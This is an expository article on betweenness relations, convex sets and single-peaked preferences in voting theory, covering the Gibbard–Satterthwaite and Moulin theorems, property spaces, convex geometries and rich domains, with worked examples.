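# Betweenness and convexity in mechanism design and voting theory

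## Voting rules, manipulation and single-peaked preferences on a line

Voting theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Mechanism design studies the broader problem of writing rules for people who have private information and may misreport it to get a better outcome. Many positive results in both fields assume that some alternatives lie between others and that people prefer alternatives nearer their favourite. *Betweenness* is the relation that specifies which alternatives lie between which others. A set of alternatives is *convex* when it contains everything between any two of its members. Tax rates, for example, lie on a line, with 30% between 20% and 40%. Economists first developed the theory for alternatives on such a line.

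### Rules and the usual conditions on them

A group of n voters must pick one alternative from a set. Each voter has a preference, which here means a ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst without ties. The top alternative is that voter's peak. A profile lists one preference for each voter. A rule is a function that picks one alternative for every profile, and the domain is the set of preferences that voters may have.

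A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get an outcome they truly prefer by misreporting their preference while all other reports stay fixed. Ordinary plurality voting is not strategy-proof, because a voter whose favorite candidate has no chance of winning often does better by voting for whichever of the two leaders they prefer. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) points out that under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is a voter's best strategy whatever they believe about the others, even if those beliefs are wrong.

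The other standard conditions are easier to meet. A rule is *unanimous* if an alternative wins whenever it is every voter's peak, and *efficient* if an alternative never wins when all voters prefer some other one. It is *anonymous* if the outcome stays the same when voters swap preferences, and *neutral* if renaming the alternatives in every ranking renames the winner in the same way. A rule is *tops-only* if its outcome depends only on the peaks, so a ballot needs only one name. A rule is *dictatorial* if one voter's peak wins at every profile. A dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else can affect the outcome.

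### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When there are three or more alternatives and voters may rank them in any order, dictatorships are the only unanimous rules that are strategy-proof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in 1973 and 1975. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) confirmed an earlier conjecture that no voting system can prevent strategic voting, for all significant systems that do not involve chance. The theorem does not apply when there are only two alternatives, because majority voting is then strategy-proof and treats all voters alike.

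Part of the proof shows where the unlimited choice of rankings is used. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, starts with two voters. Suppose voter 1's peak is a, voter 2's peak is b, and a unanimous, strategy-proof rule picks a compromise c.

1. Voter 1 moves b up to second place, right behind a, and changes nothing else. Strategy-proofness implies that the outcome either stays at c or moves to b, the only alternative whose rank has changed. It cannot stay at c, because both voters now prefer b to c and a unanimous, strategy-proof rule is efficient. So b wins.
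2. Voter 2 then moves a up to second place, right behind b. Since b was voter 2's peak before and after, b still wins.
3. Now let the voters make the same two changes in the opposite order. By the same reasoning a wins after voter 2's change, and a still wins after voter 1's.

Both routes lead to the same final profile, but b wins on one and a wins on the other. This is a contradiction, so c could not have won at the original profile. The remaining steps show that the same voter determines the winner at every profile, and induction extends the result to any number of voters.

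All of this depends on voter 1 being free to rank b second. If the alternatives have a natural order and c lies between a and b, voter 1 may not have that freedom, since someone whose favourite is a would probably prefer the nearer c to b. Moreno and Walker observe that the original theorem left open whether better rules exist when the alternatives have a natural structure of this kind. Theorists who want rules that are neither manipulable nor dictatorial have therefore looked for domains that exclude some rankings, preferably those that nobody would have.

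### Black's single-peaked preferences

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, had described the best-known domain of this sort in 1948. The alternatives lie on a line, and each voter has a favourite, called the peak. A preference is *single-peaked* if, whenever y lies between the peak and z, the voter ranks y above z. On either side of the peak, the voter likes alternatives less the further away they are. The definition does not restrict comparisons between alternatives on opposite sides of the peak, so a voter whose peak is 5 may rank 9 above 4 or 4 above 9.

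Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if the politician's second choice were 70% and the third 40%. They also prove that a voter's preferences are single-peaked exactly when, for every alternative z, the alternatives the voter likes at least as much as z form an unbroken stretch of the line, which is the same as a convex set.

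Single-peakedness is a severe restriction. Of the m! possible rankings of m alternatives on a fixed line, only 2^(m−1) are single-peaked. For the whole numbers from 0 to 10, that is 1,024 out of 39,916,800. In return, the restriction rules out cycles in majority voting. Without it, three voters could have the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, so that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who noticed it in the eighteenth century. An alternative that beats every other in pairwise votes is a Condorcet winner, and this cycle has none.

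Black showed that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median peak beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote. The median peak, m, is the peak of the middle voter when voters are ordered from left to right by their peaks. If a rival x is to the right of m, every voter whose peak is at m or to its left prefers m to x, because m either is that voter's peak or lies between the peak and x. These voters include the middle voter and everyone earlier in the order, so they are a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that m beats any rival to its left.

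The median is also strategy-proof. Elkind and colleagues prove this for any rule that picks a Condorcet winner, with an argument that depends little on the alternatives lying on a line. Suppose a wins but some voter prefers b. A majority prefers a to b, and that voter is not part of it. The majority remains whatever the voter reports, so b cannot become the Condorcet winner.

### Five voters on a scale from 0 to 10

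Let five committee members choose a number between 0 and 10, with peaks at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. The median is 3.

The voter at 8 would like a higher outcome but cannot get one by misreporting. Reporting 10 instead of 8 gives the ballots 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, and the median is still 3, as it is for any report of 3 or more. A report below 3 lowers the median. For example, a report of 0 gives the ballots 0, 1, 2, 3, 9, and the median falls to 2. The voter at 2 would like a lower outcome and cannot get one either. Any report of 3 or less leaves the median at 3, and a report of 5 raises it to 5.

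If the rule instead takes the average, the outcome is 4.6, and the voter at 8 can raise it to 5 by reporting 10. Every voter can move the average a little in the direction they want, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

The committee can also write down four fixed ballots before anyone votes, then take the median of all nine numbers. The outcome depends on where the fixed ballots lie.

| Fixed ballots | All nine in order | Outcome | What the rule amounts to |
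|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 3 | the plain median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 1 | the smallest peak |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 7, unless all peaks lie on one side of it |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 8, 9 | 4 | a stand-in for the average |

No voter has a reason to lie under any of these rules. Voters cannot influence the fixed ballots, so the reasoning about the median still applies. With the fixed ballots 2, 4, 6 and 8, for instance, the voter at 8 gets 4 by reporting either 8 or 10, and gets 3 by reporting 0.

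### Moulin's theorem

In 1980 Hervé Moulin proved that there are no others. On the domain of all single-peaked preferences on a line, a rule for n voters is strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient if and only if there are n−1 fixed alternatives α₁, …, αₙ₋₁ such that the outcome is always

median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where p₁, …, pₙ are the voters' peaks. Kim Border and James Jordan later read the fixed ballots as the peaks of "phantom" voters, and the name has stuck.

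Jennings and colleagues give the main idea behind why strategy-proofness, which only rules out profitable lies, forces such a specific formula. Suppose the outcome is x and some voter's peak p lies to the left of x. If a different report by this voter could move the outcome to some y below x, then a voter with peak p who ranks y above x would gain by lying, and the domain contains such a preference. So no report by a voter on the left can move the outcome further left, and it follows that the outcome stays at x if that voter's ballot moves to 0. Similarly, ballots to the right of x can move to 10 without changing the outcome.

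Hence the outcomes at profiles where every ballot is 0 or 10 determine the entire rule. If the rule is anonymous, only the number k of ballots at 10 matters, which leaves n+1 values α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ … ≤ αₙ, called phantoms. Efficiency requires the outcome to be 0 when everyone votes 0 and 10 when everyone votes 10, so α₀ = 0, αₙ = 10, and n−1 free choices remain. In the last row of the table, the phantoms are evenly spaced, so two ballots at 10 and three at 0 produce the outcome 4, while three at 10 and two at 0 produce 6. Jennings and colleagues prove that this is the only strategy-proof rule whose outcome is proportional to the number of ballots at 10 whenever every ballot is 0 or 10.

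If we drop efficiency, the two extra phantoms are allowed again, and so are some odd rules. For example, six phantoms at 5 make 5 the outcome for our committee whatever anyone reports. The version with n+1 phantoms also requires the possible outcomes to form an unbroken stretch of the alternatives. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that a strategy-proof rule on this domain is tops-only exactly when this condition holds. A majority vote between only 0 and 10 is anonymous and strategy-proof, but a voter whose peak is 5 could prefer either, so the peaks do not determine the result. Moulin assumed the tops-only property from the start. Efficient strategy-proof rules have it automatically, because every alternative is then a possible outcome.

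Dropping anonymity enlarges the family of rules again. Moulin's general formula has one parameter for each subset of the n voters, or 2ⁿ parameters. A committee of five therefore needs 32, while the anonymous rules need at most six. Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* gives an example with two voters and two fixed points. If voter 1's peak lies between the fixed points, it is chosen whatever voter 2 prefers. If it lies beyond one of them, voter 2 can pull the outcome back, but only as far as that point.

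Much of this depends on the domain containing *all* single-peaked preferences, because the sliding argument needed a voter with peak p who ranks a possibly distant y above x. In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) keep only the symmetric preferences, under which a voter compares alternatives by their distance from the peak. More rules are then strategy-proof, since fewer preferences in the domain could give a voter a reason to lie. These rules include versions of Moulin's medians in which the outcome jumps at certain points. Theorists call a domain *rich* when it contains enough different preferences for a characterization to hold, and the exact condition varies from paper to paper.

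Moulin's theorem allows rules other than the plain median. For example, placing four phantoms at 7 biases the outcome toward 7, but the rule is still strategy-proof. Requiring neutrality rules out this bias. Dasgupta and Maskin combine neutrality with strategy-proofness (which for them also covers lies by coalitions), efficiency, anonymity and some further conditions, and show that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies them all on any domain where some rule does. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, derive the median without assuming strategy-proofness. They consider rules that may select several alternatives, and require that no selected alternative could lose a majority vote to an unselected one under any preferences with the same peaks. They also require that shifts in the most extreme peaks not change the outcome. The median is the only efficient rule that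 meets both requirements.

### What the line contributes

Whether a strategy-proof rule can have more than two possible outcomes on a line depends on the voters' preferences as well as the order of the alternatives. If single-peaked preferences are reversed, each voter has a worst point and likes alternatives better the further they are from it, as residents might when a town has to place a polluting factory. Elkind and colleagues report that every strategy-proof rule on this domain has at most two possible outcomes, the two ends of the line.

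Distances do not matter either. Stretching the scale between 3 and 8 to ten times its length would leave every single-peaked ranking, every median and every proof above unchanged. The definition of a single-peaked preference uses only which alternatives lie between which others, and the median of three numbers is the one that lies between the other two.

Betweenness can also be defined on other sets of alternatives, such as trees, grids and lists of yes-or-no decisions, but Black's and Moulin's results do not always extend to the same ones. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, recall that Black's conclusion fails once candidates differ in more than one dimension, whereas Barberà states a version of Moulin's theorem for grids of any dimension. Which feature of the line does each result depend on, and which other sets share that feature?

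## Betweenness relations, convex sets and convex hulls

To compare the line with other sets of alternatives, we need a definition of betweenness that does not mention a line. A *betweenness relation* is a set of triples (x, y, z), and y lies between x and z when (x, y, z) belongs to the set. Here x, y and z can be tax rates, candidates or packages of decisions.

Geometers studied such relations long before economists did. *A characterization of locally ordered ternary relations in terms of digraphs* (2025) traces the idea from Pasch and Peano to Hilbert, who treated betweenness as a relation among three points, and then to Huntington and Kline, who gave eleven alternative sets of axioms for it in 1917. Voting theory needs weaker axioms, because these describe points in a single row and so exclude trees, grids and lists of yes-or-no decisions.

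### Intervals, hulls and half-spaces

The *interval* [x, z] is the set of all alternatives between x and z, and a set is convex if it contains the interval between any two of its members. The intersection of convex sets is also convex, because each of them contains everything between any two alternatives in the intersection. Every set A therefore has a smallest convex set containing it, its *convex hull*. Vannucci (2015), in *Network geometry and the scope of the median voter theorem*, defines the hull as the intersection of all convex sets that contain A. In a finite set of alternatives, one can find the hull by adding to A everything that lies between two of its members, then repeating this with the enlarged set until nothing new appears.

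A *half-space* is a nonempty convex set whose complement is also nonempty and convex. On the scale from 0 to 10, a half-space is everything on one side of a cut, such as "3 or less" or "4 or more". The scale can be cut in ten places, so it has twenty half-spaces.

### Five conditions on betweenness

Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, work with a finite set of at least three alternatives and use five conditions.

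- T1 (reflexivity): x and z themselves belong to [x, z]. This excludes the strict sense of "between", in which 3 does not lie between 3 and 5.
- T2 (symmetry): whatever lies between x and z also lies between z and x. This excludes relations with a direction, such as "the bus from x to z passes y" on a one-way loop.
- T3 (transitivity): if x′ and z′ lie in [x, z], and y lies in [x′, z′], then y lies in [x, z]. In other words, every interval is convex. Vannucci gives a four-point relation that T3 excludes: c lies between a and b, and d lies between c and b, but d does not lie between a and b.
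- T4 (antisymmetry): if y lies between x and z, and z lies between x and y, then y and z are the same alternative. Without T4, a voter with peak x and single-peaked preferences might have to rank y above z and z above y.
- T5 (separation): if y does not lie between x and z, some half-space contains x and z but not y. This excludes relations with too few cuts to account for what is not in between.

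*Betweenness relations and Fuzzy betweenness relations in fuzzy metric spaces* (2026) observes that the many definitions of betweenness differ mainly in their transitivity condition. T3 is a mild condition, and the line satisfies several stronger ones.

T5 is much more demanding and implies T1, T2 and T3. To prove T3, suppose that x′ and z′ lie in [x, z] and y lies in [x′, z′], but y does not lie in [x, z]. By T5, there is a half-space that contains x and z but not y. The half-space is convex, so it contains x′ and z′, and therefore y, a contradiction. Similar arguments give T1 and T2. T5 does not imply T4. If every alternative lies between every two others, T5 holds because there is nothing to separate, but T4 fails.

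### Where betweenness comes from

The simplest source of a betweenness relation is an order, such as the usual order on the real line. In this relation, y lies between x and z when x ≤ y ≤ z or z ≤ y ≤ x.

A graph also defines a betweenness relation. Its points are the alternatives, and its edges join some pairs of them. An alternative y lies between x and z if it is on at least one shortest path from x to z. On a tree, a connected graph without cycles, only one path joins any two points, and the interval between them is that path. In a graph with an edge between every two points, each interval contains only its two ends. Nehring and Puppe call this betweenness *vacuous*.

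Their own preferred source is a list of properties. They identify a property with the set of alternatives that have it, so "the tax rate is 10% or less" is the set of all alternatives with such a rate. A *property space* is a set of alternatives with a list of properties that meets three requirements:

1. At least one alternative has each property.
2. The negation of every property on the list is also on the list.
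3. For any two different alternatives, the list includes a property that one has and the other lacks.

An alternative y lies between x and z if it has every property that x and z share.

The order on a line is a special case, with properties of the form "w or more" and "w or less". Applying the same properties to each coordinate of a grid produces rectangles. Suppose a council chooses a tax level and a spending level, both whole numbers. The interval between (2, 3) and (5, 7) contains all 20 pairs with a tax level from 2 to 5 and a spending level from 3 to 7. The straight segment between these two points contains no other grid point, so no other pair would be between them if "between" meant "on the straight line between".

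Distances and lattice operations also define betweenness relations. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) defines when one ranking of candidates lies between two others.

### Why the five conditions amount to a list of properties

Nehring and Puppe show that a betweenness relation comes from some property space exactly when it satisfies T1–T5. The proof is short and explains why half-spaces matter.

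Suppose first that the relation comes from a property space. T1 holds because x and z each have all the properties they share, and T2 holds because the order of x and z does not matter. T3 holds because any property that x and z share also belongs to x′ and z′, and therefore to y.

For T4, suppose y and z are different, y lies between x and z, and z lies between x and y. The list includes a property H that y has and z lacks. If x has H, then x and y share it, so z must have it. If x lacks H, then x and z share its negation, so y must lack H. Both cases contradict the choice of H.

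For T5, if y does not lie between x and z, then x and z share a property that y lacks. Any alternative between two that have this property also has it, and because the property's negation is also on the list, any alternative between two that lack the property also lacks it. The alternatives with the property therefore form a half-space.

For the converse, all the half-spaces of a relation that satisfies T1–T5 serve as the properties. Half-spaces are nonempty, and their complements are also half-spaces. They separate any two distinct alternatives x and y because, by T1 and T4, the interval [x, x] contains only x, so T5 gives a half-space that contains x but not y. These properties reproduce the original relation. If y lies between x and z, every half-space that contains x and z also contains y, because half-spaces are convex. If y does not lie between them, then by T5 some half-space contains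 x and z but not y.

Much of this depends on the requirement that the negation of a property is also a property. *A Theory of Qualitative Similarity* pairs relations that are only reflexive, symmetric and transitive with families of sets that are closed under intersection and meet a further convexity condition. Such a family need not contain the complements of its sets, so a separating half-space may not exist.

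Different lists of properties can generate the same betweenness. With five alternatives and the vacuous betweenness, every nonempty proper subset is a half-space, so there are 30 half-spaces. But the ten properties "is x" and "is not x", for each alternative x, are enough to generate this betweenness.

The properties also don't have to mean anything to a voter. In one of Nehring and Puppe's examples, each alternative has an opposite. Every alternative lies between any given alternative and its opposite, but no third alternative lies between any other two. A half-space then consists of one alternative from each pair of opposites, chosen arbitrarily. Nehring and Puppe acknowledge that such sets have no natural interpretation as characteristics of the alternatives. T5 guarantees that suitable cuts exist, but not that anyone would want to vote on them.

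### A cube, a cycle and a graph that fails

Suppose a town must decide whether to build a pool, a library and a park. Three digits represent each possible decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 110 means a pool and a library but no park. The eight possible decisions are the corners of the cube {0,1}³, and an edge joins two corners when they differ in exactly one digit.

A shortest path from 000 to 110 changes the first two digits and keeps the third, so [000, 110] consists of 000, 100, 010 and 110. In general, y lies between x and z if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. If x and z differ in k digits, the interval has 2ᵏ members, so [000, 111] is the whole cube. The nonempty convex sets are the 8 corners, the 12 edges, the 6 faces and the cube itself. Only the faces have complements that are nonempty and convex, so there are six half-spaces. They correspond to the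 properties "pool", "no pool", "library", "no library", "park" and "no park".

A less obvious case is the 6-cycle, where the alternatives 1 to 6 are arranged around a circle with an edge between neighbours. The interval [1, 3] is {1, 2, 3}, but [1, 4] contains all six points because both ways around are equally short. A half-space therefore cannot contain two opposite points, and must consist of three consecutive points, such as {1, 2, 3} or {2, 3, 4}. There are six such half-spaces, and they satisfy T5. For instance, 4 does not lie between 1 and 3, and the half-space {1, 2, 3} contains 1 and 3 but not 4.

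We can now describe each point by three yes-or-no answers: whether it belongs to {1, 2, 3}, to {2, 3, 4} and to {3, 4, 5}.

| Point | In {1, 2, 3}? | In {2, 3, 4}? | In {3, 4, 5}? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 100 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 110 |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | 111 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 011 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 001 |
| 6 | no | no | no | 000 |

The 6-cycle is thus a cube with two opposite corners, 010 and 101, missing. Each individual answer occurs in some alternative, but no alternative has either of these two combinations of answers.

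A graph on five points a, b, c, p and q has an edge from each of p and q to each of a, b and c, and no other edges. The shortest paths from a to b go through p or q, so [a, b] = {a, b, p, q}. The shortest paths from p to q go through a, b or c, so c lies between p and q but not between a and b. The interval [a, b] is therefore not convex, which violates T3, and the hull of {a, b} is the whole graph. T5 also fails, because every convex set that contains a and b also contains c. The graph has no half-spaces. Nehring and Puppe use it to show that betweenness in a graph does not always come from a property space.

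All three graphs are *bipartite*, meaning that one can colour the points with two colours so that every edge joins points of different colours. Chepoi (2024), in *Separation axiom S₃ for geodesic convexity in graphs*, reports that half-spaces separate every two points of a bipartite graph exactly when the graph fits into a cube of some dimension without changing any distances. A graph fits in this way if one can give each point a string of 0s and 1s, as in the table, so that the distance between two points equals the number of digits in which their strings differ.

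T5 holds for the same bipartite graphs. If T5 holds, half-spaces separate every two points, as the proof above showed, so the strings exist. Conversely, if the strings exist, y is on a shortest path from x to z exactly when its string matches theirs at every digit where theirs match each other, so the digits serve as properties. The graph on a, b, c, p and q has no such strings.

### Convex geometries

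So far, convexity has depended only on *pairs* of alternatives, which are sometimes not enough in the plane. No three of the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (2, 4) and (2, 1) lie on a line, so none lies between two others. But (2, 1) is inside the triangle formed by the other three. In *Back to Fundamentals*, Richter and Rubinstein (2015) give the everyday example of Canada, which is culturally between the United States, the United Kingdom and France. They therefore start from hulls, using an operator K that maps each set A to the set K(A) of all elements between the members of A.

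Paul Edelman and Robert Jamison defined a *convex geometry* in 1985. In Richter and Rubinstein's version, K must satisfy four conditions. First, K(A) contains A, and the hull of the empty set is empty. Second, if B contains A, then K(B) contains K(A). Third, taking the hull a second time adds nothing. The hulls of any betweenness relation satisfy these three conditions, but they may not satisfy the fourth, *anti-exchange*. It requires that if A is convex, a and b are different elements outside A, and a belongs to K(A ∪ {b}), then b does not belong to K(A ∪ {a}).

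Points in the plane illustrate anti-exchange. Let A consist of (0, 0) and (4, 0), let b be (2, 4) and let a be (2, 1). Adding b to A brings a into the hull, because a lies inside the resulting triangle. Adding a instead gives a flatter triangle that does not contain b. If a lies between b and the members of A, then b is further out than a, so adding a to A cannot bring b into the hull. *Realization of abstract convex geometries by point configurations, Part 1* (2007) notes that any finite set of points in a Euclidean space of any dimension satisfies anti-exchange under the ordinary convex hull.

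Chalopin, Chepoi and Knauer list two equivalent forms of the condition in *Geometry of convex geometries* (2024). The first is that any convex set other than the whole set can be extended by one element and remain convex. The second is that every convex set is the convex hull of its *extreme points*, the elements whose removal leaves it convex.

The four corners of a square, viewed as the cube {0,1}², fail all three versions. The edge {00, 01} is convex. Adding 11 to it brings in 10, which lies between 00 and 11, and adding 10 brings in 11, which lies between 01 and 10. This violates anti-exchange, and it also means the edge cannot grow by one corner at a time. The whole square has no extreme points, because each corner lies between its two neighbours. These failures come from the betweenness relation, not the positions of the points. Under the ordinary hull in the plane, no corner of a square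 lies between the others, so every set of corners is convex and anti-exchange holds.

### Convexity from orderings

Richter and Rubinstein obtain hulls from a set of rankings ≥₁, ≥₂, …, which they call *primitive orderings*:

K(A) = {x : for every k there is some a in A with x ≥ₖ a}.

One can think of the orderings as criteria for judging the elements. An element is outside the hull of A if it ranks below every member of A on at least one criterion. The left-to-right order and its reverse together generate the usual convex sets on a line, because an element outside the hull of A is either to the left of every member of A or to the right of every member.

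Any set of orderings without ties generates a convex geometry in this way, and every finite convex geometry can be generated by such a set. Richter and Rubinstein present this as a new theorem, but Chalopin and colleagues credit it to Edelman and Jamison's 1985 paper.

The argument for anti-exchange depends on the criteria having no ties. If a is outside the convex set A, some criterion places a below every member of A. If adding b brings a into the hull, b must be no higher than a on that criterion. Without ties, b is strictly lower than a and every member of A, and is therefore outside K(A ∪ {a}). With ties, b could be level with a, and the argument fails, as it does on the square. The square's hulls come from four criteria (the first digit, the second digit and their reversals), and each of them ties some corners.

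For the converse, we start from the empty set and add one element at a time until we have the whole set, keeping the set convex at every stage. We then rank the elements in order of entry, with the earliest at the top. The rankings from all the ways of doing this generate K. On a line, they are exactly the single-peaked rankings, since we start at some point and keep extending the interval to the left or right. Two of these rankings are enough to generate the same convex sets.

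Property spaces and convex geometries overlap, but neither class contains the other. The square is a property space but not a convex geometry. A single ordering generates a convex geometry in which the hull of one element contains everything above it. Its betweenness relation violates T4, so it does not come from a property space. If every primitive ordering comes with its reverse, the result is both a convex geometry and a property space, because "at or above w on criterion k" and its negation then serve as properties.

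Vannucci states a version of anti-exchange using only intervals: if x and y are different, x lies between v and y, and y lies between x and z, then x lies between v and z. This holds on a line or a tree, where the path from v to y and the path from x to z overlap and together form the shortest path from v to z. It fails on the square with v = 00, x = 01, y = 11 and z = 10. Both assumptions hold, but x does not lie between v and z, because the combined path goes around three sides of the square while a single edge joins v to z.

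## How betweenness defines single-peaked preferences

Black's definition of a single-peaked preference works for any betweenness relation, not just the one on a line. A preference with peak p is *generalized single-peaked* if the voter prefers y to z, written y ≻ z, whenever y lies between p and z and differs from z.

Any single ranking meets this condition for some betweenness relation, such as the one that places the alternatives in a line from best to worst. The restriction comes from requiring all voters' preferences to be single-peaked for the *same* relation.

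### Good and bad properties

In a property space, Nehring and Puppe give an equivalent definition. A preference is single-peaked exactly when one can sort the properties into good and bad ones so that:

1. Of every property and its negation, one is good and the other is bad.
2. If y and z are different and y has every good property that z has, then y ≻ z.
3. Some alternative has all the good properties.

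To see why, suppose a preference is single-peaked and let the good properties be those of its peak. Conditions 1 and 3 then hold. The properties z shares with the peak are z's good properties, so y lies between the peak and z exactly when y has all of them. Condition 2 therefore restates single-peakedness. Conversely, if the three conditions hold, the alternative with all the good properties is the peak. It has no bad properties, so the same reasoning shows that the preference is single-peaked.

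Condition 2 means that a property is good or bad regardless of which other properties an alternative has. Condition 3 excludes ideals that no alternative meets. On the 6-cycle, for example, no point has the code 010, so "no, yes, no" cannot be a voter's list of good answers.

On the scale from 0 to 10, the good properties for a voter with peak 3 are "w or more" for every w up to 3 and "w or less" for every w from 3 upward. The alternative 5 lacks "3 or less" and "4 or less", while 4 lacks only "3 or less", so the voter must rank 4 above 5. But 2 and 4 each have a good property that the other lacks, so the voter may rank them either way.

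On the cube, where a town decides on a pool, a library and a park, a voter who wants the pool must want it whatever happens to the library and the park. Economists call such preferences *separable*. A voter with peak 110 must rank 001 last and 100 above 101, but may rank 100 and 010 in either order. Each peak allows 48 rankings, so 384 of the 40,320 rankings of the eight decisions are separable. A voter who wants either a pool or a park but not both does not have separable preferences. Nehring and Puppe give the example of European Union members choosing which issues to decide by majority vote. A country that cares how many issues are on the list does not have separable preferences, because one issue could then substitute for another.

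Under the vacuous betweenness, no third alternative lies between any two, so every ranking is single-peaked. The unrestricted domain of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is therefore a generalized single-peaked domain, and any theorem about all such domains has to cover both Moulin's median rules and dictatorships.

### Rich domains

Nehring and Puppe do not require the domain to contain every single-peaked preference. They call two alternatives *neighbours* if no third one lies between them, and they call a domain rich if it meets two conditions:

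- R1: if x and y are neighbours, some preference in the domain has x first and y second.
- R2: if y does not lie between x and z, some preference in the domain has peak x and ranks z above y.

Proofs about strategy-proofness, such as the sliding argument for Moulin's theorem, use voters with particular preferences, and R2 guarantees that those preferences are in the domain. For example, R2 requires that some voter with peak 3 can rank 9 above 2. Symmetric single-peaked preferences violate R2 because they rank options by distance from the peak, so a voter with peak 3 always ranks 2 above 9.

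A rich domain can still be small. For each peak from 1 to 9 on our scale, take the single-peaked ranking that puts everything left of the peak above everything right of it, and the one that does the opposite. Then add the only single-peaked ranking for each end of the scale. These 20 rankings, out of 1,024, satisfy R1 and R2, and every rich domain on the scale contains them. For instance, R2 requires a ranking with peak 3 that puts 10 above 2, and only one single-peaked ranking does so.

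The *additive* preferences form another rich domain in any property space. A voter with such preferences gives each good property a positive weight and ranks alternatives by the total weight of the good properties they have.

### Reading betweenness off a domain

We can also start with a set D of rankings and look for a betweenness relation that fits it. Nehring and Puppe let y lie between x and z if every ranking in D with peak x puts y above z. (By convention, z also lies between x and z.) They prove that D is a rich single-peaked domain for some property space exactly when:

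1. This relation satisfies symmetry (T2), transitivity (T3) and separation (T5).
2. Every alternative is the peak of some ranking in D.
3. If, for every third alternative w, some ranking in D with peak x puts y above w, then a single ranking in D has x first and y second.

R2 needs no separate condition. If y does not lie between x and z, then by definition some ranking with peak x puts z above y. Condition 3 gives R1, because its "if" part holds exactly when x and y are neighbours.

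Symmetry can fail, for example when the domain contains every ranking of a, b and c except a-c-b. The only ranking left with peak a is a-b-c, so b lies between a and c. But the ranking c-a-b has peak c and puts a above b, so b does not lie between c and a. These five rankings are therefore not a rich single-peaked domain for any property space.

The method also reveals structure that is not obvious from the alternatives. Suppose a town divides ten units of money among roads, schools and parks. Each voter's utility is the sum of three terms, one for each service, and each term rises with spending on that service, but by less with each extra unit. Then an allocation y lies between allocations x and z exactly when its spending on every service lies between theirs. For example, (4, 4, 2) lies between (6, 2, 2) and (2, 6, 2), but (4, 3, 3) does not, because its spending on parks is higher than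 in either.

To see why these voters respect this relation, suppose y lies between a voter's peak x and another budget z. We can turn z into y by moving one unit at a time from a service a that has more than at x to a service b that has less. At x, the voter would lose by moving a unit from b to a, so the last unit of b is worth more there than an extra unit of a. Since extra units are worth less and less, the unit we take from a is worth no more than an extra unit of a at x, and the unit we add to b is worth at least as much as the last unit of b at x. Every move is therefore an improvement, so y ≻ z.

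These voters always want more of everything, so without a budget they would have no peak. Nehring and Puppe point out that their peak depends on the budget.

### Closeness to the peak or compromise

Under generalized single-peakedness, an alternative between the peak and z counts as closer to the peak than z, and is therefore better than z. A different idea is that an alternative between x and z is a compromise, so it should not be strictly worse than both. A preference with one peak is *unimodal* if this holds for every pair x and z, not only for pairs that include the peak.

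The difference matters most when voters can be indifferent, so we now allow ties and write x ~ y for indifference. Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness in Bounded Distributive Lattices*, complain that the literature sometimes conflates the two conditions. They note that Moulin's definition lets a voter with peak 3 be indifferent between 4 and 5. Such a preference can be unimodal, but it is not single-peaked in Nehring and Puppe's sense.

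The *upper contour set* of w is the set of alternatives the voter likes at least as much as w. A preference with one peak is unimodal exactly when all its upper contour sets are convex. Cardin proves this for a general class of convex structures in *Convex preferences as aggregation of orderings*. If the preference is unimodal and x and z are in the upper contour set of w, anything between them is at least as good as the worse of the two, and therefore at least as good as w. Conversely, if all upper contour sets are convex, the upper contour set of the worse of x and z contains both of them and everything between them, so nothing between them is worse than both.

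For strict preferences, the two conditions agree on trees:

- Suppose a strict preference is unimodal, and y lies between the peak p and z but is neither of them. Then y cannot be worse than both p and z. It is worse than p, so it is better than z. This argument works for any betweenness relation.
- Suppose a strict preference is single-peaked on a tree, and y lies between x and z but is neither of them. If y is the peak, it is better than both. Otherwise, removing y from the tree leaves x and z in different pieces, and the peak is in at most one of these. The path from the peak to x or the path from the peak to z must therefore pass through y, so y is better than x or better than z.

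The second argument fails on the square {0,1}². The ranking 00 ≻ 10 ≻ 01 ≻ 11 is single-peaked, because a voter with peak 00 only has to rank 11 last. But 11 lies between 10 and 01 and is worse than both, so the ranking is not unimodal.

In fact, no strict ranking of the square is unimodal. With peak 00, 11 must be at least as good as the worse of 10 and 01. But 10 and 01 both lie between 00 and 11, so each of them must be at least as good as 11. It follows that 11 ties with the worse of the two. Savaglio and Vannucci list the three possibilities for each peak, which for 00 are:

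- 00 ≻ 10 ≻ 01 ~ 11
- 00 ≻ 01 ≻ 10 ~ 11
- 00 ≻ 10 ~ 01 ~ 11

The ties come from the shape of the convex sets. In a strict ranking, the upper contour sets grow by one alternative at a time. In a convex geometry, a convex set can always gain one alternative and stay convex, but on the square an edge cannot. On the cube, convex sets have 1, 2, 4 or 8 members, so a unimodal voter has at most four levels of satisfaction, and at least four of the eight decisions tie for last.

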